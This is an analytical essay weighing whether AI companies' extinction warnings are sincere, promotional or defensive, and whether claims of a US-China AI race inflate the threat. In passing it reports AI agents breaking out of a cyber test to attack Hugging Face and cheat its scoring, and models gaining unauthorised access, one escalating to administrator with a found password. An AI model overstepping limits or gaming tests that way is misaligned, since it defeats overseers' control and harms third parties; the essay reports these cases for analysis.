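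The exemptions are a good answer to concerns about start-ups. In the example above, the company with $20 million in revenue would pay nothing. They are a weaker answer to LeCun, because Meta is far too large to qualify. A rule that made developers responsible for how people use their models would also be hardest on those who had given a model away and could not take it back. Amodei said he wanted rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks, but how much room they would leave depends on the specific rules.

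Some critics accuse Anthropic of doing too little to warn officials or support regulation. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on a forum for the effective altruism movement, alleges that the company opposed independent agencies, whistleblower protections and enforcement before harm occurs, while appearing to support strong oversight. *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* claims that Anthropic discusses extinction in public, but that its lobbyists raise the subject with officials hardly more than those of its main rival, OpenAI. Samin offers no record of these conversations. If he is right, it is hard to see how Anthropic could be using fear to capture regulators, since it would be frightening the public rather than officials. But it might still be using public concern to build a reputation for safety.

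Amodei also denied that warnings from AI leaders were the main reason the public dislikes AI. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, reports his view that people already distrust companies and governments, and that being honest about the risks harms a company's credibility no more than ignoring them would. In making this sensible argument for candour, Amodei also admits that candour may be good for business, which is Serazio's point.

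### Alexander's evidence that the fear is sincere

The blogger Scott Alexander gave the most detailed defence of the warners in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026). He argues that experts outside the companies are as worried as those inside, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that many people have given up money or jobs to speak out. Alexander isn't neutral, because he had co-written a forecast of dangerous AI with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whom he uses as an example.

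For the views of outside experts, Alexander relies on a survey by the research group AI Impacts. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the researchers sent invitations in December 2024 to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. They received 2,052 responses, or about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. Of the 1,489 who answered the relevant questions, 51% saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Alexander's "over half" is correct by a narrow margin.

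People who worry about AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it. If they were twice as likely as their colleagues to reply, the true share would still be about 34%. (Halving the 51 worried answers in every 100 gives 25.5, which is 34% of 25.5 + 49.) Self-selection can have a much larger effect in a small audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a Harvard event on the subject gave a median answer of 40% to 60% before it began, compared with 5% among AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The two groups answered slightly different questions at different times, so self-selection explains only part of the gap.

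The survey does not show that outsiders are "just as concerned". Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is for extinction alone, within ten years. The surveyed researchers were given no deadline and could count a permanent loss of power as well as extinction, so an answer of 10% from them is a milder claim than his. AI Impacts thinks that staff of the leading companies were probably underrepresented, which also makes the survey a poor way to compare them with everyone else.

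Other experts have given lower numbers. Participants in an earlier forecasting tournament put the chance that AI causes human extinction this century near 3%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. But *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. Serious concern is common among people with no AI company to promote, so the companies did not invent it as marketing. Amodei and Hubinger are, however, at the more alarmed end of expert opinion.

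Alexander also cites the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as unaffiliated experts who became alarmed in 2023. Hinton worked at Google until that year, so he fits better among those who left a company to speak. The two shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, who isn't worried and now runs an AI company worth about $3 billion. Of these three, a tiny sample, the man with the largest commercial interest gives the most reassuring account.

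The evidence about Amodei's past is stronger. In October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry, he took part in a long discussion about the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he told a podcast that he hoped companies racing to build advanced AI would cooperate on safety. His 2026 call for coordination therefore repeated an old idea, which the prospect of selling shares cannot have produced. That prospect could still have affected when and how forcefully he spoke.

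### What people gave up to speak

A person who stands to lose money by giving a warning is harder to suspect of giving it for money. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although Alexander says refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. OpenAI dropped its threat to take back such shares after a public outcry, but he could not have counted on that when he refused.

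Coxon's sacrifice is harder to measure. Alexander writes that Coxon "likely" gave up millions of dollars in shares. But according to Axios, he had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and technology companies usually make new employees wait a year before they own any shares. He probably gave up shares he expected to earn, not shares he already owned. That is still a real loss two months before the company's listing, and he couldn't be sure that his warning would get the 142 million views it received on X.

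Coxon says many of his colleagues are more alarmed in private than in public. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt" and that many executives and senior researchers soften their fears for the press. Threat inflation would normally produce the reverse, as in the Iraq case, where officials dropped the doubts that the secret estimate contained. Coxon's is one person's account, but an earlier one agrees with it. In July 2023 the journalist Kevin Roose wrote that dread was "a dominant theme" of his conversations at Anthropic (quoted in Willison 2023).

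Other researchers who left AI companies have voiced similar concerns. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a non-profit research group, warned in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" that people would lose control of AI irreversibly and very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left Anthropic in February 2026 with a letter saying that staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

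Resignations are a biased sample because someone who leaves an AI company without a warning rarely makes the news. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, and a few alarmed departures are little evidence of what the rest believe. A set of video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind has the same problem. Palisade Research, the non-profit that made them, found the interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they are not representative, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. In one of the interviews, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

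### Sincere beliefs that suit the business

Most observers who have looked closely at Anthropic think its leaders mean what they say. After years of covering corporate claims, Albergotti concluded in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025) that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it". But interest can shape even a sincere belief. George Keegan, for example, sincerely looked for Soviet missiles in monasteries, and the Strategic Air Command had reason to promote officers like him.

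Investors may select AI founders in a similar way. Amodei told *Fortune* in 2023 that his group at OpenAI strongly believed that AI would keep improving as developers used more computing power, and that developers also needed to make it safe. The first belief is a reason to raise billions of dollars and also why he thinks the danger is large. Someone who expected AI to stay weak would neither warn about it nor persuade anyone to pay for the computers. The people who run AI companies will therefore tend to be alarmed, or at least very impressed, even if none of them exaggerates.

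Self-interest may affect people's views on what to do about AI more than their views on how dangerous it is. Anthropic's leaders believe that AI could be catastrophic and also that a careful company should build it. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, accepts that the staff are truly worried but thinks that by building AI anyway they make it seem acceptable for anyone to do so. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and puts the chance of extinction at about half, told Reuters that the companies overstate how far they need to coordinate, since any of them could stop. The companies' belief that stopping alone would do little good allows them to stay in business.

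The companies' warnings have also changed as their listings approached, but not in the way Ng would predict. Amodei once said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. By August 2026 he was saying that it multiplies what workers produce, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had softened his message too. Ma notes that both companies were preparing to sell shares. They may have changed their minds about jobs, or they may have decided that this warning put people off. Over the same period, Amodei's warnings about losing control of AI became stronger.

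### Warnings written for protection

Some of the companies' warnings look more like defensive overwarning than advertising. The clearest example is Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October 2026. American law requires a company that sells shares to the public to describe the risks, and investors who lose money can sue if it left out an important one. Anthropic wrote that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that there was concern about this within the company.

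Anthropic's IPO filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). SpaceX, which sold shares in June, used 38 of more than 250 pages. Anthropic's risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Jay Ritter, a professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

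The formula for the warning threshold explains why a lawyer would include almost anything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one more paragraph costs the company $50,000 by deterring a few investors, and that leaving it out would cost $500 million in lawsuits if the danger came about. The paragraph is then worth including at any probability above 0.01%. The lawsuits would follow a smaller catastrophe, since extinction would leave no claimants. So the mention of extinction in the prospectus is almost no evidence about how likely extinction is. The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, a Bloomberg editorial, overlooks this when it says that Anthropic "conceded" the danger in a regulatory filing.

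The prospectus is better evidence about past events, because a company can face legal penalties for a false statement in one. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic repeated in it the account of the cyberattack that LeCun had dismissed, saying that a Chinese state-sponsored group had attacked about 30 targets and entered a few of them. It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during tests. One model used a password it had discovered to become an administrator and viewed a person's private information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own, which is somewhat reassuring, although the company was judging its own products.

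If alarm attracts investors, a company should sound most alarming when it asks them for money. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who worries about AI himself, found the reverse in a close reading, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He writes that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated most problems of control as ordinary ones, and played down the danger "quite a lot". This counts against Ng's theory about investors. Anthropic's founders still told prospective shareholders in a letter that they had created the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers.

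A warning protects a product maker less than it protects an intelligence analyst. The analyst did not create the danger, so having warned of it is a complete defence. A company that says its product might cause a catastrophe, and then sells it, gives its opponents evidence that it knew of the risk. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that a coalition of advocacy groups has sued Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus may protect it against claims from shareholders while exposing it to claims from everyone else.

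Safety classifications are another kind of defensive warning. The large developers test new models against danger levels they set for themselves, and they sometimes apply a high level because they cannot prove that the model is below it. In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under stricter security rules while saying it had not established that the model needed them. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks. Eleven days later Kahn told readers that Astra posed "critical" risks, without the qualification. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, and then began releasing Astra to selected customers with limits on its hacking abilities.

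A company's statement that it "cannot rule out" a danger is much weaker evidence of danger than it sounds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's tests fail to rule out a danger 95% of the time when the danger is real and 40% of the time when it is not. A reader who thought the danger 10% likely before the warning should then think it about 21% likely. (The probability of a real danger that the tests fail to rule out is 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, the probability of a harmless model that they fail to clear is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and 0.095 is 21% of the total.) A company may still treat a danger as real until its tests rule it out, much as the Rumsfeld commission of 1998 asked analysts to reason about hostile missiles. Following this rule adds security costs and loses sales, but critics can reply that a "critical" rating also makes a product look impressive.

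### Claude Mythos Preview and the British tests

Outsiders can check some claims about dangerous AI. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release it to the public. According to the company, the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave a few dozen organisations access so they could fix their software before criminals had similar tools. A sceptic could easily see the warning as advertising, since it also promoted the model's abilities.

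The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, published its own evaluation within about a week. Mythos solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking problems, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute also tested Mythos on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which the institute estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16.

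The institute acknowledged that its simulated network had no active defenders and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended networks once inside, but it could not say how the model would do against well-defended ones. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, a result that a success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% could plausibly have produced. The institute did not check Anthropic's figure of thousands of flaws in real software.

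The evaluation therefore confirms that Mythos was a real advance and that Anthropic had reason for caution, but it does not confirm the most dramatic claims. It is nearly useless as evidence of motive, because a powerful hacking model gives a company reason both to boast and to warn honestly. Anthropic gave up sales by holding the model back, which favours the honest explanation. But it later acknowledged in its prospectus that it had underestimated its computing needs, so it may not have been able to serve everyone who wanted Mythos in April.

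Much of the summer's alarm came from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a cyber test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scoring them and to cheat on it. Ng accepts these facts and calls them "engineering problems to be solved", like the faults that once made aeroplanes unsafe. People who fear extinction see an early example of systems acting together against their makers' wishes. The investigation settled what happened, but the two sides disagree about whether engineers can fix such faults as fast as the systems improve.

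### Acts that cost the companies money

In late September 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its set limits in internal tests. OpenAI had also paused some of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Both steps would be expensive as publicity, which suggests that the company believed its test results. They are weaker evidence that anyone there expects extinction, since a company preparing to sell shares would also hold back a product that might embarrass it. Ng credited OpenAI with taking its agents' security more seriously, but he regards that as normal engineering.

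Anthropic made its clearest sacrifice when it refused to let the American government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Defense Department declared the company a supply-chain risk. Courts have since ruled both ways on that decision. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its public positions could bring investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*. A company concerned only with money would have tried to avoid losing government business, as Anthropic has. But the dispute was about how people use AI, not about whether AI will escape control.

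In February the company gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that favours AI safety rules and opposes groups backed by OpenAI's investors. A supporter would see the donation as the company acting on its beliefs, while Sacks would see it as an attempt at regulatory capture. The sum was about 0.005% of the company's $380 billion valuation at the time, so it cannot show much commitment to either aim.

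Amodei's call to slow down has required little sacrifice from Anthropic so far. The company's June post made a slowdown conditional on agreement among its global competitors and a way of enforcing it. Mowshowitz likewise reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. A conditional offer can be sincere even though it requires no sacrifice until the others accept, because a company that stops alone may lose its position to a less careful rival.

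Critics also point to Anthropic's safety policy, which the company introduced as a commitment to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* describes how the company loosened the policy in steps, each at a higher valuation. In October 2024 it replaced some numerical limits with vaguer ones, and SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9. The essay also notes that the original policy already allowed Anthropic to revise its commitments if other developers did not match them.

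The warnings did not put investors off. Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its announced range of $70 to $78, and raised a record $81.3 billion. The shares opened at $111.50. The demand fits Ng's view that investors like to hear about danger, but the company's revenue for the first nine months of the year had risen from $2.5 billion to $33.2 billion, which would be reason enough to buy the shares. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, so any of them who had issued a warning in September stood to gain if it had raised the price.

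On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace the training and release of its systems for as long as safety required. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He attached no condition about competitors this time. The seven founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so outside shareholders can neither stop nor force a slowdown.

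## Warnings that China will win the AI race

American executives, officials and legislators often warn that the United States could lose its lead in AI to China. *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) reports that after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong language model in January 2025, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". *Is America Winning The AI Race?* (Svab, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent: "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this."

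Sputnik set off alarm over a missile gap that did not exist, and critics think the warnings about China repeat the mistake. Claims about Chinese AI are easier to check than claims about Soviet missiles were in 1959, because Chinese companies publish many of their models and outsiders can test them.

### What the warners want

Most of these people say that China could soon take the lead, and that a particular policy would prevent it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article drawn from a forthcoming academic paper, describes how technology companies have used the idea since 2017.

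| Who gives the warning | What they ask for | What they could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, and Alex Karp of Palantir | More military spending on AI | Defence contracts |
| Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | Fewer state and federal rules | Lower costs for their products and investments |
| OpenAI | Faster data-centre building, more government use of AI, looser copyright | Cheaper training and a large customer |
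| Dario Amodei of Anthropic | Tighter controls on chip exports to China | Weaker Chinese rivals |
| Nvidia | Freer chip sales | Revenue from China |

Anthropic and Nvidia both talk of winning against China but want opposite policies on chips. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that China could surpass the United States economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first, so it should not get the best chips. Nvidia says that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Each company's remedy suits its business, which is good evidence that interest affects the remedy. It is weaker evidence that interest affects the warning, since companies that disagree on policy might both warn about China because the danger is real, or because doing so helps win support in Washington. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that people in Washington know you can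 "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

Some of the companies' warnings came at convenient moments. When senators questioned Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, in 2018 about the misuse of Facebook users' data, he said that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would make Americans fall behind Chinese competitors. Two years earlier he had jogged around Tiananmen Square while courting the Chinese government. In 2017, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most mental work. He said OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch", but that opinion does not show what Altman believed.

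Transformer also discloses an interest. Its main funder, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, has close links to Anthropic and has funded some of the think tanks behind the export controls. But the article criticises Amodei and the controls as well, so it is not simply an argument for Anthropic's position.

Politicians mostly use the warning to argue for lighter rules. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Vice President JD Vance, who fears that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI, and Senator Ted Cruz, who wants to beat China through innovation instead of European-style regulation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend. David Sacks, then at the White House, wanted both lighter rules and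 Chinese AI that ran on American chips. Because of the same rivalry, President Biden's officials had instead restricted chip exports to China from October 2022.

### The case that this is another missile gap

*Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) argues that people misread Beijing's capabilities when they say that slowing American AI would let China win. Several years earlier, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* warned about claims of an "AI gap", pointing out that America and its allies dominated the supply of advanced chips and that most Chinese doctoral students in the United States stayed there.

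The Bulletin essay's second case is the atomic bomb. American scientists rushed to build one for fear that Germany would get there first, though Hitler decided in June 1942 not to make a similar effort. The essay still accepts that the scientists were right to start, given how little they knew, which means that a mistaken belief about a rival can be reasonable.

Much of the case for the analogy concerns China's intentions, since American analysts also misjudged Soviet intentions. Transformer reports that China's main AI plan does not mention AGI and is mostly about using AI in industry. The government has not pooled the country's computing power for one large project either. But several Chinese company heads say they want to build AGI, and a state secretly racing for it might publish the same plan. American intelligence agencies judged in their March 2026 annual threat assessment that China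 was the "most capable competitor" in AI and aimed to displace the United States as the leader by 2030, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. Their judgment of China's aims is alarming, but they did not conclude that China was ahead.

A *Foreign Policy* article, as summarized in Russian in Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, draws a different lesson from 1957. It argues that Washington is again measuring the wrong thing, this time the quality of the best models. China cares more about how widely people use AI, and wants AI agents and smart devices to reach 70% adoption by 2027, though it has not made clear what that figure measures. On this view, the danger may be real, but American officials are misjudging where it lies.

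### How many months behind

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a single index and measures how long Chinese models take to match the scores of earlier American ones. Since 2023, every model at the top of the index has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14 months.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, said the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March (Business Today, 2026). The percentage comes from Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives the ratings as 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for the leading Chinese model.

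Arena ratings work like chess ratings, in which only the difference between two players matters. A difference of 39 points means that voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The 2.7% is 39 divided by 1,464, so it depends on where the scale starts. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every rating, voters' preferences would be the same but the gap would be 8.4%. The figure cannot be converted into a lead in months, and it is weak evidence about performance on hard tasks, because two chatbots can please ordinary users almost equally while one is a much better programmer.

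Tests of harder skills show a larger difference. Heffernan reports that a joint American and British government assessment found Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model released in July 2026, significantly weaker at hacking than the newest American models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that in late November the best American model scored 65 on the Intelligence Index, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese model scored 47. However, Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests.

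Even a single index can give several estimates of the lag. Epoch AI also found that since January 2026 open-weight models, which include most of the leading Chinese ones, had trailed closed models by an average of four months and eight points. It reports that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, eight points is nearly seven months. The two estimates may differ because the frontier moved faster than usual in 2026. The estimate also depends on the method, because companies release models at intervals and two models rarely have the same score. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that an analyst can date the gap from the nearest American model above the Chinese one, which underestimates the lag, or from the nearest below, which overestimates it, or can fit a smooth line through the scores.

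The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* gives the lowest estimate of the gap, two to three months, down from 12 to 14. Chinese state media also favor low estimates, for reasons similar to Khrushchev's when he encouraged American fears about his missiles. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the gap had fallen to around 3%, "the lowest on record". That cannot be right if it was using Stanford's measure, which stood at 2.7% in March.

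### What the figures leave out

Epoch dates models by their public release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this understates the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The article adds two months, for a lead of about nine. Carlos Perez, a security specialist, told The Cipher Brief that China also runs models it has not released, so the true gap could be smaller or larger than the public one.

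Computing power is harder to count than models, and estimates of the American lead vary. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much as the leading Chinese ones. For the country as a whole, Freedom Frequency's *America and China* estimates that the United States has about seven times as much as China, and Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) puts the figure at nine times. A participant in ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* says that China has the equivalent of about a million top-grade chips and the United States more than thirty million, but that Chinese companies can rent nearly a million more in Southeast Asia.

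These differences matter less than they seem to. The Institute for Progress estimated that a 16-fold advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, or a little over three months per doubling. If that relationship holds, a 7-fold advantage would give a lead of about nine months and a 30-fold advantage about sixteen, so none of these estimates suggests that China should be ahead.

According to the institute, Chinese models are less than 13 months behind because distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, closes about half of the gap. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. The accusation supports export controls that Anthropic wants, so the company is an interested party. Several Chinese companies deny relying on distillation.

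No index of AI models measures military use. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes Chinese army documents that request AI models, including one for propaganda and "psychological attack" systems. The Cipher Brief argues that a lead of a few months means little in war, because armed forces take years to absorb new technology. If so, China could gain a military advantage with slightly worse models by deploying them sooner. This is a more plausible danger than a Chinese lead in the models themselves, but improving American models would do little to prevent it.

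### Where the analogy holds

Much of the evidence for the missile gap came from the Air Force, which was an interested party. Today's figures on America's AI lead are public, come mostly from universities, research institutes and testing companies, and are consistent with the warners' own numbers. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, who was arguing for speed, as saying that America was "only six to nine months ahead" and that every month counted. Epoch found a similar lead, whereas the Air Force's missile forecasts were far too high. If officials are inflating the threat from China, they are exaggerating the consequences of losing the lead more than the chance of losing it.

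Those consequences depend on whether the race has an end. Arbel and Tokson argue that it has no end, because discoveries in AI spread quickly. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek had a comparable one four months later. Bauschard (2026) accepts in *The Race to What?* that democracies need to keep up, but says Amodei has not explained how a small lead in models would become military domination.

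*The AI danger that matters most?* (Thiessen, 2026) quotes the best reply, from Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril. A country that was behind in missiles could catch up by building more, but Brose says that if AI helps to build better AI, a country that falls behind may never catch up. He sells AI weapons, but the argument doesn't depend on that. If he is right, losing the lead would be so harmful that even a small probability of it would justify racing. If a permanent loss were 99 times as harmful as racing without need, racing would be justified once the probability of that loss passed 1%. Arbel and Tokson think racing could itself bring war or an AI that nobody controls. If that made a permanent loss only three times as harmful as an unnecessary race, the threshold would be 25%.

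If Brose is right, the advantage also lies with whoever is ahead now, which is the United States. That is a reason not to stop for long, but neither his argument nor a narrowing gap shows that defeat is near. ChinaTalk compares the Chinese companies to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader, and such a rider can stay close without being able to pass. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would have about six months' fewer models to learn from. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore ask how much of China's progress would continue if America slowed down. Like Parrack, they start from the view that slowing down would be good for safety, so they too have a cause to defend.

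Independent figures have moved in both directions, though until the spring of 2026 most showed China catching up. In late November Tom's Hardware reported that China's lag could grow from three to six months to about nine, because Washington had tightened the rules on renting chips abroad and American companies had become better at blocking distillation. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column in the Hindustan Times, says the American lead was already widening before then. If controls widened the lead, the warnings helped to prevent what they predicted. Testimony published by the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, credits the controls with holding back Chinese chips, while an essay in Lawfare argues that three years of controls did not stop the gap in models from narrowing.

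### Little sign of fear of blame

No official is publicly known to have admitted warning about China for fear of being blamed later, as several officials admitted doing about swine flu. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a former adviser to President Biden says he became convinced between 2018 and 2020 that computing power would decide the competition, but could not yet prove it when he reached the White House in 2021. He describes a sincere belief, though an official who acted from fear of blame might give the same account.

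Officials do have reasons to fear looking soft on China. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to let the Commerce Department restrict Chinese use of American chips in overseas data centres, according to *The Nvidia Scandal Could Help America Win the AI Race*, an investment newsletter from Banyan Hill. Some members may have voted out of that fear, but a majority that large could equally reflect agreement with the measure. The newsletter also cites an Axios report that officials accused the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, of holding up chip restrictions that President Trump had approved three times, and that Bessent confronted him about it. Lutnick's colleagues can now see how much trouble an official can face for appearing slow about China. But that quarrel broke out in late 2026, after Schumer, Vance and Bessent had given their warnings.

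## Tests for telling the two motives apart

Few people explain their warnings as candidly as the health officials of 1976 did, so a reader usually has to infer the motive from what the warner does. The seven cases suggest six things to check: where the warner's errors fall, how certain they claim to be, whether their private and public statements agree, how they respond to contrary evidence, what remedy they want, and what they lose by warning. Each test is wrong or inconclusive in at least one case.

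### What each motive predicts

An interested party should make its largest errors where it gains most. The Air Force's bomber forecasts of 1960 fit this, since they differed most from the other services' for the later years, on which budgets for new weapons depended. A defensive warner should instead lean towards alarm on any subject where critics have recently punished a miss, even if an alarm there would bring no money or votes. The most useful test therefore compares two questions on which the motives predict different errors. Jervis tried this by comparing the intelligence agencies' judgments about Iraq's weapons with their judgments about al-Qaeda, but the evidence on the two questions differed too much to isolate the motive.

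This test is not enough on its own. In 1960, the Army's and Navy's low estimates of Soviet missile numbers suited their budgets and were also the closest to the truth. When estimates line up with budgets, self-interest has probably affected some of them, but the pattern does not show which ones are wrong.

Certainty is another clue. A defensive warner has little reason to claim it, because a warning that something "may" happen protects the warner if it does and limits the embarrassment if it doesn't. An interested party needs the audience to act, and caveats weaken the case for acting. Kennedy's move from arguing for caution to claiming without qualification that the Soviets would be ahead fits that pattern. But the analysts who wrote the 2002 estimate had strong reasons to fear missing a threat, and they claimed high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Interested warners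 can also hedge, as Bush did when he asked Americans to imagine the September 11 hijackers armed by Saddam Hussein.

The best evidence of intent is a gap between the probabilities a person gives in private and in public, because a defensive warner has no need to misstate the odds and would probably give them if asked. A difference in tone is a poor substitute. In March 1976 Sencer's memorandum sounded more alarmed than most of the vaccine committee privately were, but this doesn't show concealment, because nobody at the meeting had asked the members for their figures.

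The test also depends on whose private judgment the critic uses. Cheney contradicted the FBI and CIA about the alleged meeting in Prague, but he may have believed what he said if he distrusted them.

A warner's response to contrary evidence may not reveal the motive, since either interest or fear can make someone cling to an alarm. It helps to look for a moment when the warner's incentives changed but the evidence did not. An interested warner should lose enthusiasm once the election is over or the contract is signed. A defensive warner should relax once someone else takes responsibility for the decision, or once a rule ends the warning automatically, as the expiry dates on American terrorism alerts have done since 2011. Kennedy's administration began to back away from the claim of a missile gap soon after he took office, which fits the electoral explanation, but taking office also gave his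 officials better access to the evidence and a new reason to reassure the public.

An official may also stand by a warning to avoid admitting a mistake and being blamed for a false alarm, as Rovner suggested of the Iraq estimate. This can happen whatever the official's original reason for giving the warning.

The remedy a warner proposes is often better evidence of motive than the warning itself. An interested party tends to ask for something it sells or already wanted, while a defensive warner may ask for very little, because giving the warning already serves its purpose. A critic can ask whether another remedy would meet the same danger without benefiting the warner, and whether the warner would accept it. Anthropic and Nvidia both warn about China but want opposite rules on chip exports, each to its own advantage. The test is unfair to specialists, who naturally recommend what they know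 how to do. The CDC proposed a vaccine in 1976 because it was a public health agency, but a vaccine was also the obvious defence against influenza.

Finally, a warning that puts the warner's money or position at risk, as Kokotajlo's did, is a statement against interest, and neither motive explains it well. A critic has to check how much the warner really gave up and whether they got something in return. Anthropic, for example, may have given up less than it seemed to by holding back Claude Mythos Preview, because it was short of computing power. The absence of a sacrifice is weak evidence about motive, since most honest warnings require little sacrifice.

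### The seven cases compared

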